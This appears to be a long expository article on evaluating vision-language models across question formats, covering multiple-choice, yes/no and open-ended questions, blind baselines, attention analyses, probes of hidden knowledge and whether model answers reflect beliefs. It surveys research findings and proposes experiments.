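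Revealing the options halfway changed the agents' search a little. Clip searches rose from 4.0% to 10.1% of next actions, while frame inspections fell from 76.2% to 70.2%. But the agents did not stop earlier or move to a different part of the video, and accuracy usually changed by only a point or two.

Two controls make it unlikely that restoring a saved state caused the improvement. Resuming a run without revealing the options, then matching the free answer to them, produced no systematic change. Revealing the options at the end of a fresh run gave slightly higher scores than the replay did.

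### How much of the gap comes from grading

For Gaia, last-step options closed 79% to 100% of the gap between open-ended and multiple-choice accuracy, but this range depends on the threshold, the judges' rating at which an answer counts as right. With a threshold of 50, the range becomes 33% to 100%, because the open-ended scores rise and leave a smaller gap to close. The average gap across all agents, benchmarks and judges, including a model that answered directly, is 13.0 points with a threshold of 50, 29.1 with 80 and 42.2 with 90. The 3.4-point result is more reliable because it compares two multiple-choice scores, which don't depend on the judges.

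On EgoSchema, the score for free answers depended heavily on how they were graded. The judges accepted at most a quarter of Gaia's free answers, but the matching model linked 72.8% of them to the right option. The right options in EgoSchema are whole sentences, such as "C uses a clay mould to shape the clay into bricks", where C is the person wearing the camera. A correct but less detailed answer can easily get a rating below 80. Most of the 60-point gap on this benchmark is therefore weak evidence of what the agent saw.

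Matching gave lower accuracy than last-step options in 17 of the 18 combinations. One reason is that answers that fitted no option counted as wrong. But even if all such answers had counted as right, Gaia would have done better with last-step options on five of the six benchmarks.

A more important reason is probably that the agent still has its observations when it chooses. Suppose it has written "a large white seabird". That description fits both the albatross and the gull, so the matching model can't choose between them, but the agent can compare both names with its observations of the bill. It may then recognise the albatross by name, rule out the other birds, or pick up a clue in the wording of the options. Piercy and colleagues note that their method can't separate reasoning at the last step from simply choosing a label.

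The result fits the idealised VLM with its single estimate, but it would also fit a model that forms a new estimate when it sees the list. It may not hold for every kind of task. Piercy and colleagues cite an experiment by Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown on 27 text-only models, in which seeing the options before reasoning raised scores much more than seeing them afterwards. A text model can work backwards from the options to an answer. An agent that has to find the right moment in a video may have less opportunity to do so.

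The replay experiment can't be run on a single photograph, because a VLM that answers directly has no search to interrupt. An evaluator could approximate it by asking the VLM to describe the bird before showing it the four names. If the VLM then chose as well as it does with the names in the original prompt, the list would probably be helping it choose an answer rather than examine the photograph.

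### Answering without the image

Options can also help because they contain clues. The simplest check is a blind baseline, the accuracy a model reaches when the image or video is withheld. Piercy and colleagues gave Gemini 3.6 Flash only the questions and options from the same six benchmarks. They also tried five simple rules that use no model, such as choosing the longest option or the one that shares the most words with the question. These are the results in per cent, with the best of the five rules for each benchmark:

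| Benchmark | Chance level | Best simple rule | Without video | With video |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NExT-QA | 20.0 | 23.0 | 40.3 | 86.7 |
| EgoSchema | 20.0 | 29.7 | 47.6 | 80.6 |
| LVBench | 25.0 | 29.2 | 40.4 | 84.1 |
| QBench-Video | 37.3 | 40.2 | 49.4 | 74.7 |
| Perception Test | 31.6 | 35.7 | 37.8 | 82.6 |
| Video-MME v2 | 12.8 | 19.9 | 26.7 | 68.2 |

Without the video, the model kept about half of its accuracy on average, though some of that was guessing. It kept 29% of its advantage over chance, ranging from 12% on Perception Test to 45% on EgoSchema. Replacing the video with a black screen gave similar scores. When the model was given the video but neither the question nor the options, it could only guess a letter, and its accuracy fell to about chance.

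Some of the questions show where this accuracy comes from. One asks for two materials that a person uses to stir paint, and only one option names two materials. Another asks why a man is moving his hand up and down a guitar, and "strum guitar" is among the options. A question about the colour of the coat Melania Trump wore to a meeting in Helsinki can be answered from news reports. Gemini may also have seen some of the questions in training, and blind accuracy doesn't separate that from general knowledge or good guessing.

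Wrong labels don't explain it either. Annotators hired by Piercy and colleagues corrected the answers to 313 of LVBench's 1,530 usable questions. This raised accuracy from 40.7% to 41.8% without the video and from 84.1% to 84.9% with it.

A question like "What bird is this?" with four bird names contains far fewer clues to the answer. The wording fits all four, so a model without the photograph can only favor the bird it expects evaluators to choose most often. POPE's yes/no questions also contain few clues, and its labels are balanced between yes and no. *Seeing without Looking* (Lan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open VLMs on POPE without the images, and accuracy fell from 94–98% to 50–57%. Clues in the text therefore can't explain much of these models' success on POPE.

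### Answering from the rest of the scene

A model can use the image without relying on a detailed view of the object in question. Lan and colleagues randomly removed 75% of the image tokens, and POPE accuracy fell by only about three points for Qwen3-VL-4B and LLaVA-1.5-7B. The remaining tokens may have contained much of the removed information, because the vision encoder had already mixed information across the image. But accuracy was still 76% to 81%, far above chance, when they blacked out 75% of the image itself.

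They then changed only the object named in the question, using images where the original answer was "yes". With the object visible, the seven models said "yes" in 93% to 99% of cases. When black pixels covered exactly the object's shape, the models still said "yes" in 67% to 94% of cases. The outline remained visible, so the black shape of an albatross above the sea could still be good evidence for an albatross. Covering a rectangle around the object lowered the rate to between 44% and 84%.

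Replacing the object with an unrelated one is a better test, because "no" should then be the right answer. Six models still said "yes" in 27% to 63% of cases. A bias toward "yes" probably doesn't explain this on its own, since the models had little preference for either answer without an image. They were probably relying on the object's surroundings, though an edited picture could also contain a second example of the original object that the edit missed.

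These results suggest one way the formats can disagree. The sea in the background may be enough for a model to answer an easy yes/no question, but not to name the bird.

Lan and colleagues didn't measure this difference directly, but they asked an open question about which objects were present. For each of 117 images, they ranked all next tokens by probability and recorded the rank of the named object. Its median rank was 85 in the original images and 458 after the object was replaced. They conclude that the model represents the object only weakly, but this is too strong, because a picture may contain many objects and the answer can begin with any of them. The change from 85 to 458 also shows that replacing the object affected the model.

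Adding an "unknown" option made little difference when the image was missing. Six of the seven models never chose it, and InternVL3-8B chose it in 11% of cases. Being forced to choose between yes and no is therefore not the only reason models give definite answers without an image.

### Blind baselines in both formats

An evaluator needs a blind baseline for each format to find out whether clues explain a gap between formats. In an extreme example, a 3D reasoning test from October 2026, VLMs saw two views of an object and had to say how many blocks it contained, either in an open-ended answer or by choosing from five numbers. As a control, the right number was always the third option.

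With the images, Gemma4-31B answered 35% of the open questions and 78% of the multiple-choice ones correctly. Without the images, it got none of the open questions right but all of the multiple-choice ones, because it always chose the third option, which was always correct. The position of the correct answer could therefore account for the entire advantage of the multiple-choice format. Shuffling the options would have removed this clue.

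Open questions can have the same weakness. GLM-4.6V-Flash's accuracy on the open block-counting question rose from 22% to 34% when the images were removed, because the model then answered "10" every time and about a third of the objects had ten blocks. In another task, which asked how many floors of an object were visible, three models without images always answered "3" and were right 43% of the time. An open question about birds would have this problem if most of the photographs showed albatrosses.

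### When a tempting wrong answer is on the list

Options can also draw a model towards a mistake. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *V-FAT*, tested 12 VLMs on 4,026 questions in which the text or common knowledge conflicts with the image. Half are multiple-choice and half open-ended. The questions come in three levels:

- **Level 1** pairs an unusual image with a neutral question. An example would be a picture of a pink albatross with the question "What colour is this bird?"
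- **Level 2** pairs an ordinary image with a false statement, such as a prompt that calls a white albatross pink.
- **Level 3** pairs an unusual image with a false statement that matches common knowledge, such as a prompt that calls the pink albatross white.

An answer that follows the text or common knowledge instead of the image counts as a bias error. For the pink albatross, this would be "white". The table shows how often the models gave each kind of answer, in per cent:

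| Answer | Multiple-choice | Open-ended |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the image | 59.0 | 49.5 |
| Bias error | 31.9 | 17.1 |
| Other error | 9.1 | 33.3 |

Models gave answers that matched the image more often when they had options, but they also made almost twice as many bias errors. Wang and colleagues conclude that options amplify bias. However, the list always included the biased answer and left out most other wrong answers. A model that would have answered "orange" for the pink albatross in the open-ended format may have had to choose between "pink" and "white". The list can turn other errors into bias errors even if it doesn't make the model more biased.

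The exact percentages are also uncertain, because they don't match the accuracies that Wang and colleagues report for each model. Those average 72.6% for multiple-choice and 61.0% for open-ended questions. The direction is the same, but the gap averages 7 points at level 1 and 16 at level 2. Part of this increase may come from a change in the task. In the level 2 multiple-choice question, the model has to choose between the image and the false statement. In the open-ended one, it has to explain the scene as if the statement were true, so a model that goes along with the statement may be following the prompt.

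Not every model benefited from the options. Gemma-3-12B averaged 46.9% on the multiple-choice questions and 55.1% on the open-ended ones.

### Whether the question changes where a model looks

*Tinted Frames* offers a different explanation: yes/no and multiple-choice questions make VLMs pay less attention to the relevant part of the image. To test whether changing the format leads to mistakes, its experiments used the following procedure:

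1. Take open-ended questions from GQA, a dataset of questions about everyday scenes, or make them by removing the options from SEED-Bench.
2. Put them to the model and keep only those it answers correctly.
3. Have GPT-5.1 turn each one into a yes/no question. For GQA, it also writes a multiple-choice version with three easy distractors. SEED-Bench questions get their original options back.
4. Put both new versions to the model, and count it as inconsistent if it gets either one wrong.

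Qwen2.5-VL, Gemma 3 and GLM-4.1V were each inconsistent on more than 15% of the GQA questions. On SEED-Bench, Qwen2.5-VL-7B's inconsistency rate reached 38%, with the worst results on tasks that involve several objects, such as counting them and judging their positions. Hard distractors are unlikely to have caused the GQA failures, because GPT-5.1 was instructed to use clearly wrong answers as distractors.

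Some of this inconsistency would appear even if the format had no effect, because the procedure keeps answers that were correct by luck and then tests the model in two closed formats. If the model answered 92% of the questions correctly in each closed format and its errors in the two were independent, it would get at least one of the two wrong on 15% of the questions (1 − 0.92²).

Errors in rewriting the questions add to the measured inconsistency. Human reviewers found that 96.5% of the yes/no versions and 94.8% of the multiple-choice versions made from open questions had correct answers. If the faulty versions all came from different questions, almost 9% of the questions would have one, and a model that understood the image could be marked inconsistent on them. The 15% figure is therefore weak evidence of how often the format itself causes a mistake.

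### Measuring attention

Attention is the set of weights that determines how much each token draws on the other tokens in a given layer of the model. Information from the image can reach the answer through several layers, so the researchers combined the weights using a method called attention rollout. For each layer *l*, they averaged the attention matrix *W* with the identity matrix *I*, which represents information that a token carries over from the previous layer:

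*A*ₗ = ½*W*ₗ + ½*I*

They then multiplied the matrices from all layers, after correcting for the fact that each token can draw only on earlier ones. The result estimates how much of the answer comes from each part of the image. They summed these amounts over the whole image and, separately, over a box around the object in question.

The analysis used all three versions of 10,000 GQA questions and about 300 questions from V\*Bench, the test of small details in large images. On GQA, 19% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's attention was inside the box for open-ended questions, compared with about 12% for yes/no and 13% for multiple-choice questions. On V\*Bench, the share fell by about half. More attention went to parts of the image with little relevant content, which for the albatross would mean less on the bird and more on empty sky.

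The difference first appeared in the middle layers, roughly 12 to 22, where the model combines the image with the text. It came mainly from the question itself. Changing the question affected attention about three times as much as changing the final instruction, such as "Answer with yes or no."

Attention to the object was also lower in the other models when the question was closed. But Gemma 3's total attention to the image was sometimes higher on yes/no questions, so closed questions don't consistently reduce total attention to the image, even among the few models tested.

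### How much attention explains

Less attention to the object doesn't necessarily cause mistakes, because checking whether a bird is an albatross may take less visual information than naming it. To test whether reduced attention was causing mistakes, the researchers changed the model's attention weights while it answered closed questions, a method known as attention steering. They either increased attention to the whole image or moved attention within the image towards the box around the object. They set the size of both changes by comparing attention in the closed and open formats.

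These are the gains in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Change | V\*Bench, yes/no | V\*Bench, multiple-choice | GQA, yes/no | GQA, multiple-choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More attention to the whole image | 2.7 | 1.6 | about 0.2 | about 0.2 |
| More attention to the object | 2.0 | 2.9 | about 1.3 | about 1.3 |

Attention can therefore affect the answers. On V\*Bench, accuracy also rose steadily as the researchers moved attention closer to its level in the open-ended format. But gains of 0.2 to 2.9 points (2.9 points is about nine questions on V\*Bench) don't establish the claim in *Tinted Frames* that misplaced attention is the principal cause of lower accuracy and inconsistency between formats.

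The gains from steering attention were small, but a more precise method might recover more of the lost accuracy. Steering multiplied attention by the same factor in every layer, although the formats had differed mainly from the middle layers onwards. Copying the full attention pattern from the open-ended question was impossible because the questions contain different words.

However, the researchers took the object's box from the dataset's annotations, so moving attention to it gives the model a hint about where to look. That hint might help just as much with open-ended questions, in which case it would not explain a difference between formats. An experiment could test this by steering attention in the open-ended format too. It could also lower attention to the object in open-ended questions to the level seen in closed ones and check whether accuracy falls.

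The replay experiment is some evidence against a large effect. If seeing the options made agents look at the wrong things, hiding them during the search should have improved accuracy, but Gaia's accuracy stayed the same or fell slightly. Gaia's choice of video clips is only loosely comparable to attention inside a VLM, though, so a closed question could still affect how a model processes a single photograph.

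Both effects could also occur together. A list may draw the model's attention away from the albatross while supplying its name. The model would then do better with the list if the name helped more than the lost attention hurt.

### Learning to look in the same way

*Tinted Frames* also tried to correct attention through training. It added eight learned vectors, which the model processes like ordinary tokens, between the question and the instruction. It trained only these vectors, using 10,000 examples. The training objective rewarded both correct answers and attention similar to that on the open-ended version of the same question.

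Inconsistency on GQA generally fell. On seven yes/no and multiple-choice benchmarks, the five models improved in 27 of 35 comparisons, did worse in five and stayed the same in three. Most changes were small. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score rose from 67.0% to 69.5% on V\*Bench but fell from 71.5% to 68.8% on HallusionBench, a test of hallucinations and visual illusions.

Nearly all of the average gain from training came from the attention objective rather than the extra practice. Averaged over four benchmarks, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 62.5% before training, 62.6% after training only on correct answers, and 64.0% after training with both objectives. This is better evidence for the role of attention than the steering results, because the training did not use boxes around the objects in these benchmarks. But the gain is small, and it could partly reflect a general improvement in how the model uses images.

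### Training on particular formats

The formats may also disagree because VLMs learn them from different examples. Developers use large collections of questions and answers to train VLMs to follow instructions, and these collections may not cover the same objects in every format. A model that has seen many examples of "Is there a bird in the image?" but few that name a species may learn to confirm that an image shows an albatross without learning to name it.

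Moondream2's high VQAv2 score fits this explanation, as does the drop in yes-bias after Wadhawan and colleagues balanced their training answers. Wang and colleagues attribute agreement with false statements partly to training that rewards models for following instructions, but they compared only finished models.

The version of the *Tinted Frames* training without the attention objective comes closer to a direct test. It gave the model practice in all three formats but raised average accuracy by only about 0.2 points, and accuracy on V\*Bench fell by 1.3 points. This suggests that a little more practice isn't enough. It is much weaker evidence about the effect of the original training, because this version could change only eight vectors and showed the model every example in all three formats.

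None of these experiments isolates the effect of training on one format. Researchers could isolate it by training four copies of the same VLM on the same photographs and labels, one with only yes/no questions, one with only multiple-choice questions, one with only open-ended questions, and one with a mixture. All four would then answer all three kinds of question about new photographs. If each single-format copy did best in its own format and the mixed copy's answers agreed most often across formats, training would be a likely cause of the disagreement.

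Even with the same number of questions, the copies would not all get the same amount of information about birds. With 200 equally likely species, the answer "albatross" carries about 7.6 bits of information. The correct letter among four options carries at most two bits, and a "yes" or "no" at most one. The copy trained on open-ended questions could therefore do better because it had learned more from each photograph. The researchers could compensate by giving the other copies more questions about each photograph, but those copies would then also get more practice in their own format.

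## What the answers show about a model's knowledge and beliefs

A VLM that picks "albatross" from a list and writes "gull" under the same photograph gives evidence to people who think it knows the bird and to people who think it doesn't. Much of their disagreement is about the word "know", which can stand for at least four claims:

| Claim | Most direct test | What can spoil the test |
|---|---|---|
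| The model can pick out the right label | Multiple-choice with hard distractors, or a pair of yes/no questions | Easy distractors, or a poorly placed threshold for "yes" |
| The model can produce the label | An open-ended question | Synonyms, general answers and faulty grading |
| The model holds the information internally | A classifier trained on the numbers it computes on the way to an answer | The classifier may find something the model never uses |
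| The model believes that the bird is an albatross | Predicting its answers and decisions about the bird from one another | Agreement with some other cause, such as training on the same questions |

A model can fit one of these descriptions without fitting the rest. CLIP can pick "albatross" from a list but can't write the word. A model that writes "albatross" under every picture of a seabird labels an albatross correctly, although it can't tell one from a gull. A model that calls the albatross a gull in every format may well have a false belief about the bird.

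### Recognition and recall

Picking a label from a list resembles recognition in human memory, and producing the label without a list resembles recall. People often recognise a name they couldn't recall, and in the tip-of-the-tongue state they feel sure they know a word but can't recall it. By analogy, a VLM that answers "albatross" only when given a list of options has the knowledge but can't access it without the list.

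The analogy with human memory is loose. In a typical memory experiment, recognising a word means remembering that it appeared on an earlier list, whereas the VLM has to classify a new photograph. A person with a word on the tip of the tongue also notices that the word is missing, but the VLM writes "gull" without indicating any gap.

Lacking a name for something may also limit a VLM more than it limits a person. Someone who has forgotten the word "albatross" can still say that the bird glides for hours over the open sea. In *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, Ashok, Chaubey and colleagues found that VLMs' ability to recall facts about a thing fell by half when they had to rely on its image instead of its name. *VLMs Need Words* (2026) reports that VLMs do much better on visual tasks when the things shown have names, and that teaching them invented names for unfamiliar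 shapes closed much of the gap. VLMs seem to use names to process a picture, as well as to write the answer.

### Answers that a model can rank but not write

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, compared writing, verifying and internal information in three text-only models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They define knowledge of a fact by ranking. Take every pair of one correct and one plausible wrong answer, and give each answer a score. Then

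*K* = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs)

*K* is the chance of choosing correctly between one right and one wrong answer drawn at random, so it works like accuracy on two-option questions. The idealised VLM gives "albatross" and "mollymawk" a probability of 0.20 each, "gull" 0.35, "gannet" 0.15 and "pelican" 0.10. Both correct names are more probable than "gannet" and "pelican" but less probable than "gull", so *K* is 4/6, although this VLM would always write "gull".

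The result depends on how the answers are scored. Gekhman and colleagues scored each answer in three ways: by the model's probability of writing it, by the probability of "True" when the model is prompted to judge whether the answer is correct, and with a probe, a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations to separate right answers from wrong ones. They used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers and added the one recorded as correct if it was missing.

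Verifying answers worked better than writing them for every model and every type of question, as the comparison with recognition and recall would suggest. The probe did better still, with a *K* on average 40% higher than that of the best score based on the model's outputs. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma.

One question was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma gave "BMW" a probability of 0.76 and "Volvo" 0.01. When verifying, it scored both "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" at 0.98. The probe ranked both Volvo answers above all the wrong ones.

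In 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the recorded answer first even though the model hadn't written it once in 1,000 attempts. This hidden knowledge was hard to use. Choosing the sampled answer with the highest probe score raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. When the researchers added the recorded answer to the candidates, accuracy reached 32.0%. A multiple-choice question helps a model in the same way, by supplying a correct answer that it would hardly ever have written.

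### From the vision encoder to the answer

For naming objects, the closest result comes from Zhang, Unell and colleagues, whose classifier used LLaVA-1.5-7B's features to identify over three times as many ImageNet pictures as the model could name. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Fu, Bonnen and colleagues (2025) looked for the same gap between a model's features and its answers in tasks that need no names. In one task, a dot marks a spot in one picture, and the model has to choose which of four lettered dots marks the matching spot in another. For example, it might have to match the tip of the bill on two albatrosses.

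They tested VLMs that other researchers had built from four vision encoders. The encoders' weights had stayed fixed during training, so each encoder was the same inside the VLM and outside it. The VLM answered a multiple-choice question. For the direct readout, a program compared the encoder's vectors for the dots and chose the most similar pair. The other tasks had similar readouts, except that judging depth required some extra training. These are the accuracies in per cent, averaged over the four encoders:

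| Task | Direct readout | VLM | VLM without the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching parts of similar objects | 43.5 | 28.3 | 30.7 |
| Matching points in two views of a scene | 67.6 | 22.1 | 24.5 |
| Which of two objects is closer | 86.2 | 64.5 | 60.5 |
| Matching parts with the same function | 33.4 | 16.3 | 15.8 |
| Matching art styles | 73.1 | 50.6 | 43.8 |
| Finding the odd object out | 54.3 | 31.9 | 31.0 |

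The VLMs did little or no better with the image than without it, while the direct readout was 15 to 45 points more accurate. The readout generally still worked on the image features inside the language model, so most of the information had survived the transfer from the encoder. Learned additions to the prompt helped only a little. Training the language model on 5,000 examples of a task usually helped more than training the encoder or the connection between the two.

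Part of the gap comes from how the researchers set up the comparison. The direct readout uses a method they chose for the task, whereas the VLM has to work out from the question what to compare. Most of these VLMs also used a language model from 2023. *DepthLM* has since trained a VLM with ordinary text answers to estimate distances as accurately as specialised vision models, so the weakness isn't inherent in the design of VLMs. Because every VLM answer in the study was multiple-choice, the results show that VLMs can leave information unused, but not that one format uses more of it than another.

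### Why a successful probe is not enough

A probe's success shows only that a classifier trained on labelled examples can recover the labels from the model's activations. A good enough classifier can also learn to recognise albatrosses from the raw pixels of a photograph, but that isn't evidence that the image file knows what it shows. Restricting the probe to a linear rule makes success more informative, but the rule could still depend on the sea behind the bird.

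Even a probe that responds to the bird itself may have found something that plays no part in the model's answers. To test for that, researchers have to change the activations:

1. Train a probe to find the direction in the activations that separates albatrosses from gulls.
2. Show the model an albatross and shift its activations towards "gull" while it answers.
3. Check whether the answer changes in each of the three formats.
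4. Repeat with a shift of the same size in a random direction, and with unrelated questions, such as the colour of the sky.

If the targeted shift changed the model's open-ended answer but not its multiple-choice answer, the model would probably be using different information for the two formats.

Some studies have made evidence more prominent to show that models underuse it. *Seeing but Not Believing* (Liu et al., 2026) found that VLMs often attend to the right part of an image while giving a wrong answer, and that highlighting this part improves accuracy. But highlighting also hides distractions, so the improvement doesn't prove that the model failed to use the evidence in its original answer.

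Models can even fail to use evidence they have stated. In *Seeing Is Not Enough*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2026) asked questions like "What color is the car?" about pictures with several cars. When five VLMs had to list the candidates first, they still gave a single answer in 10% to 85% of cases. This may reflect conversational habits more than perception, since the question implies that there is only one car and a cooperative speaker might pick the most prominent.

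Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, set a higher bar for calling an internal representation belief-like. They want to find a mark of truth, something inside the model that tags a claim as true or false and helps determine what it writes. They propose four requirements, which a representation can meet to different degrees:

- **Accuracy:** the tags are mostly right on subjects the model has learned about.
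- **Coherence:** the tags respect logic, so that "this is an albatross" and "this is not a bird" don't both count as true.
- **Uniformity:** the same kind of tag works across subjects, for cars as well as birds.
- **Use:** the model relies on the tags when it produces its output.

A probe that detects albatrosses falls well short of this because it finds features of the bird, whereas a belief would involve the claim that the bird is an albatross. High accuracy on labelled photographs does not test the other three requirements.

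### The argument against belief

Disagreement between formats suggests a simple argument that VLMs lack beliefs about what they see:

1. Anyone who believes that the bird is an albatross will answer accordingly, however someone asks.
2. VLMs don't answer accordingly in every format.
3. So they don't believe that the bird is an albatross.

The conclusion follows from the premises only for photographs on which the answers conflict. GPT-4o was right in all three formats on more than half of ConBench's sensation images, so the argument doesn't apply to those. The argument could show that a model lacks particular beliefs, but not that it has no beliefs.

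Even people who hold a belief don't always answer consistently when the question format changes. A careful birdwatcher may refuse to report an albatross without a better view but still choose it from a field guide. Someone who is 40% sure can reasonably say "no" to albatross and then pick it as the likeliest of four birds. Others have forgotten the name, or respond differently when the wording changes. Hase, Kozareva and colleagues (2021) warn in *Do Language Models Have Beliefs?* that strict definitions of belief exclude many beliefs that people hold.

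A more plausible premise is that believers answer consistently unless something interferes, such as response bias, low confidence or a missing name. But if we allow enough of these exceptions, no set of answers could count against a belief, so each exception needs its own test.

Adjusting the thresholds on *NaturalBench* corrected many of GPT-4o's mistakes but still left a quarter of the groups wrong, so response bias seems to explain only some of the errors. If a model fails an open-ended question because it can't produce the name, it should accept "albatross" and reject "gull" when it sees those words. People are inconsistent too, but less so than o3, at least on easy photographs. They got all four answers right in most of *NaturalBench*'s groups, far more often than o3 did.

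Apparent conflicts between a vision-language model's answers aren't always real. Someone who believes that a bird is an albatross can reasonably call it "a seabird", and wrong labels or faulty grading can make compatible answers look contradictory.

Evaluators also usually put each question in a new conversation, and a model that reasons before answering may reach a different conclusion each time. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, measured this in two language models. They sampled several lines of reasoning about the same written case and asked for a probability several times after each. About half of the variation in the answers came from which line of reasoning the model had followed. Conflicting answers from two conversations are a contradiction if the belief belongs to the trained model, but are more like a disagreement between two people if it belongs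 to a single conversation.

### Predicting one answer from the others

Since belief seems to come in degrees, researchers can measure how belief-like a model's answers are. Hase and colleagues did this in 2021 with small text-only models of about 100 million parameters. The models gave the same answer to two wordings of a question 69.5% of the time on one dataset and 25.8% on another.

The models did worse on logic. If a viper is a vertebrate, it has a brain, so a model that answers that a viper has no brain should also answer that it is not a vertebrate. The models followed this rule in only 16.5% of cases. They were more consistent when they were right. On the first dataset, correct answers stayed the same after rewording 91.8% of the time, compared with 61.4% for wrong answers.

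Smolin and Wilder's main experiment is more forgiving, because it allows a belief to show up noisily and with a different threshold in each kind of question. It follows an idea from philosophy called interpretationism, on which a system has beliefs if assuming that it has them, and acts rationally on them, predicts its behaviour well enough. They gave nine language models 500 cases, all described in text, in each of three areas: kidney disease, the party game Werewolf, and the results of social science experiments. Each case came with 16 prompts, some asking for a probability and others for a decision. The statistical model assumes a single degree of belief *z* for each case, which affects a yes/no decision *j* as follows:

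logit Pr(yes) = *α*ⱼ + *β*ⱼ logit(*z*)

Here logit(*z*) is the logarithm of *z*/(1 − *z*), *β* measures how strongly the decision depends on the belief, and *α* and *β* together set the threshold. The same belief can produce very different rates of "yes" answers, depending on the threshold. For example, if the model's belief that the bird is an albatross is 0.40 and *β* is 4, it answers "yes" 17% of the time with a threshold of 0.5 and 85% of the time with a threshold of 0.3.

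Smolin and Wilder estimated *z* from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked the held-out answers correctly in roughly 80% to 95% of comparisons, compared with 50% by chance. Weaker models' answers were much harder to predict.

The prompts also described the same decision in different ways. For the albatross, the model would be told to say "yes" if the probability is above a third, warned that missing an albatross is twice as bad as a false report, or offered a bet that wins two points if the bird is an albatross and loses one if it isn't. A model that puts the probability at 0.40 should say "yes" every time. Weaker models often needed more confidence to take the bet, but GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three models shown in detail, treated the descriptions almost alike. Herrmann and Levinstein had doubted that bets could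 reveal a model's beliefs, since it can't collect winnings, but hypothetical bets seem to work for strong models.

This is good evidence that "belief" can usefully describe how some models behave when they work with text. It doesn't settle whether they have beliefs in any richer sense, and it doesn't cover photographs. An evaluator could run the same test on the albatross by estimating *z* from yes/no questions and using it to predict what the VLM chooses from a list. It would be sensible to ask for a probability too, since in the best models that one answer gave over 90% of the predictive power of all the others combined.

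The nearest result with images comes from Barua, Mahowald and Rudman's *Vision-Language Models Integrate Conflicting Evidence Like Biased Bayesian Observers* (October 2026). They gave four small VLMs an image and a text that supported different answers, such as an image of a blue sky and a description of a grey one. They first compared the probabilities the models gave to the two answers when the prompt listed neither. Then they listed both answers as options and let the model reason before choosing, asking twice with the option letters swapped.

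The models chose the same answer both times in 75% to 80% of cases. In 75% to 82% of these stable cases, that answer also had the higher probability. Across all cases, the models chose the higher-probability answer both times 59% to 65% of the time. Barua and colleagues call their measurement a probe, but it uses only output probabilities, so it can't reveal information that the outputs don't reflect.

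The mismatches are fairly consistent with a model being partially confident in its answers. Agreement in the stable cases was 63% to 69% when the two probabilities were close and 82% to 94% when they were far apart.

### Which measure to prefer

The main argument for open-ended questions is that people who photograph a bird and ask what it is don't supply four possible answers. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) make this argument for text questions in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*. They propose answer matching, in which an LLM judge checks whether a free-form answer means the same as a reference answer. This is easier than judging the answer without a reference.

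They tested it on hard mathematics problems, where a program can check free answers exactly. The table shows how well several methods agreed with the program, using Scott's π, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for agreement by chance:

| Method | Scott's π |
|---|---|
| Answer matching with a model of 1.7 billion parameters | 0.97 |
| A judge of 671 billion parameters without the recorded answer | 0.72 |
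| Asking about each option separately | 0.43 |
| Ordinary multiple-choice | 0.26 |

Asking about each option separately gave almost the same accuracy as answer matching, about 50% compared with 52%. But at that accuracy, a π of 0.43 means that this method agreed with the program on only about 72% of the questions. On two sets of exam questions with answers in words, recent matching models agreed with human graders about as well as the graders agreed with each other.

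The comparison favours open-ended questions because its standard is whether the free answer was right. It shows that multiple-choice scores are a poor substitute for free answers, but they may still be a good measure of the ability to choose. Answer matching also needs questions with one clear answer, and more than half of the exam questions did not have one. "What bird is this?" has the same problem if the grader has to decide whether to accept "seabird".

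Chandak and colleagues also object that the options reveal too much about the answer. They trained a small model to choose among the ten options in MMMU-Pro, a harder version of MMMU, without giving it the question or the image, and it was right 51% of the time. That figure is far above the 10% expected by chance, though it may be inflated, because MMMU-Pro contains its questions in two forms and a random split can put one form in the training data and the other in the test.

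Multiple-choice questions with hard distractors are still useful. The scoring is clear, and the evaluator can choose which confusion to test, such as whether a model can tell an albatross from a gull. Some real tasks also come with a list of possible answers, such as sorting photographs from a survey of twenty known species. Chandak and colleagues themselves suggest reporting multiple-choice scores alongside answer matching, because a model might learn to fool the matcher with vague or multiple answers.

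Agreement across formats is the behavioural measure most relevant to belief, but it has to be considered together with accuracy, because a model that always calls the bird a gull is perfectly consistent even when it is wrong. Probes are the only one of these methods that can detect information that appears in none of the model's answers, but they require access to the model's activations, which outside researchers don't have for most commercial models.

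Open-ended questions with careful grading are the best default for testing most claims about what a VLM can do for its users. A claim that the model can't distinguish two birds also requires asking it to choose between them, because a model that fails to write "albatross" might still be able to tell the two apart.

### Training the answers to agree

If a model's answers conflict, its developers can train it to make them agree. *Benchmarking and Improving Generator-Validator Consistency of Language Models* (2023) did this with text models. The model acts as a generator when it answers a question and as a validator when it judges whether an answer is correct. The two are consistent if the validator accepts the generator's answer. The training method, called consistency fine-tuning, needs no labels. It collects both kinds of response and trains the model on the consistent pairs.

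Consistency improved across six tasks, and the models also became better at generating answers, judging them, or both. A simple calculation shows how accuracy can rise without labels. Let *a* be the accuracy of the generated answers, *H* the share of right answers that the validator accepts, and *F* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Among the accepted answers, the share that is right is

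*aH* / (*aH* + (1 − *a*)*F*)

If *a* is 60%, *H* is 80% and *F* is 20%, then 86% of the accepted answers are right, and the model trains on better answers than it usually gives. With a strong yes-bias, such as an *H* of 95% and an *F* of 80%, the share is only 64%. If the validator accepts everything, the filter does nothing. The method therefore depends on the validator catching the generator's mistakes. For example, a VLM that writes "gull" for an albatross and then confirms that answer would train on its own error.

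The training uses no labels or outside feedback, so it adds no new facts about birds. Any gain in accuracy has to come from better use of what the model already had, which fits Gekhman and colleagues' finding that models can verify more answers than they can write. The model can produce more correct labels but may not hold more information, so whether it has gained knowledge depends on which of the two is meant.

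Agreement can also rise without accuracy improving. A VLM that writes "gull" and then rejects it could become consistent by writing "albatross" or by learning to accept "gull". Only labelled photographs that the model didn't train on can show which happened.

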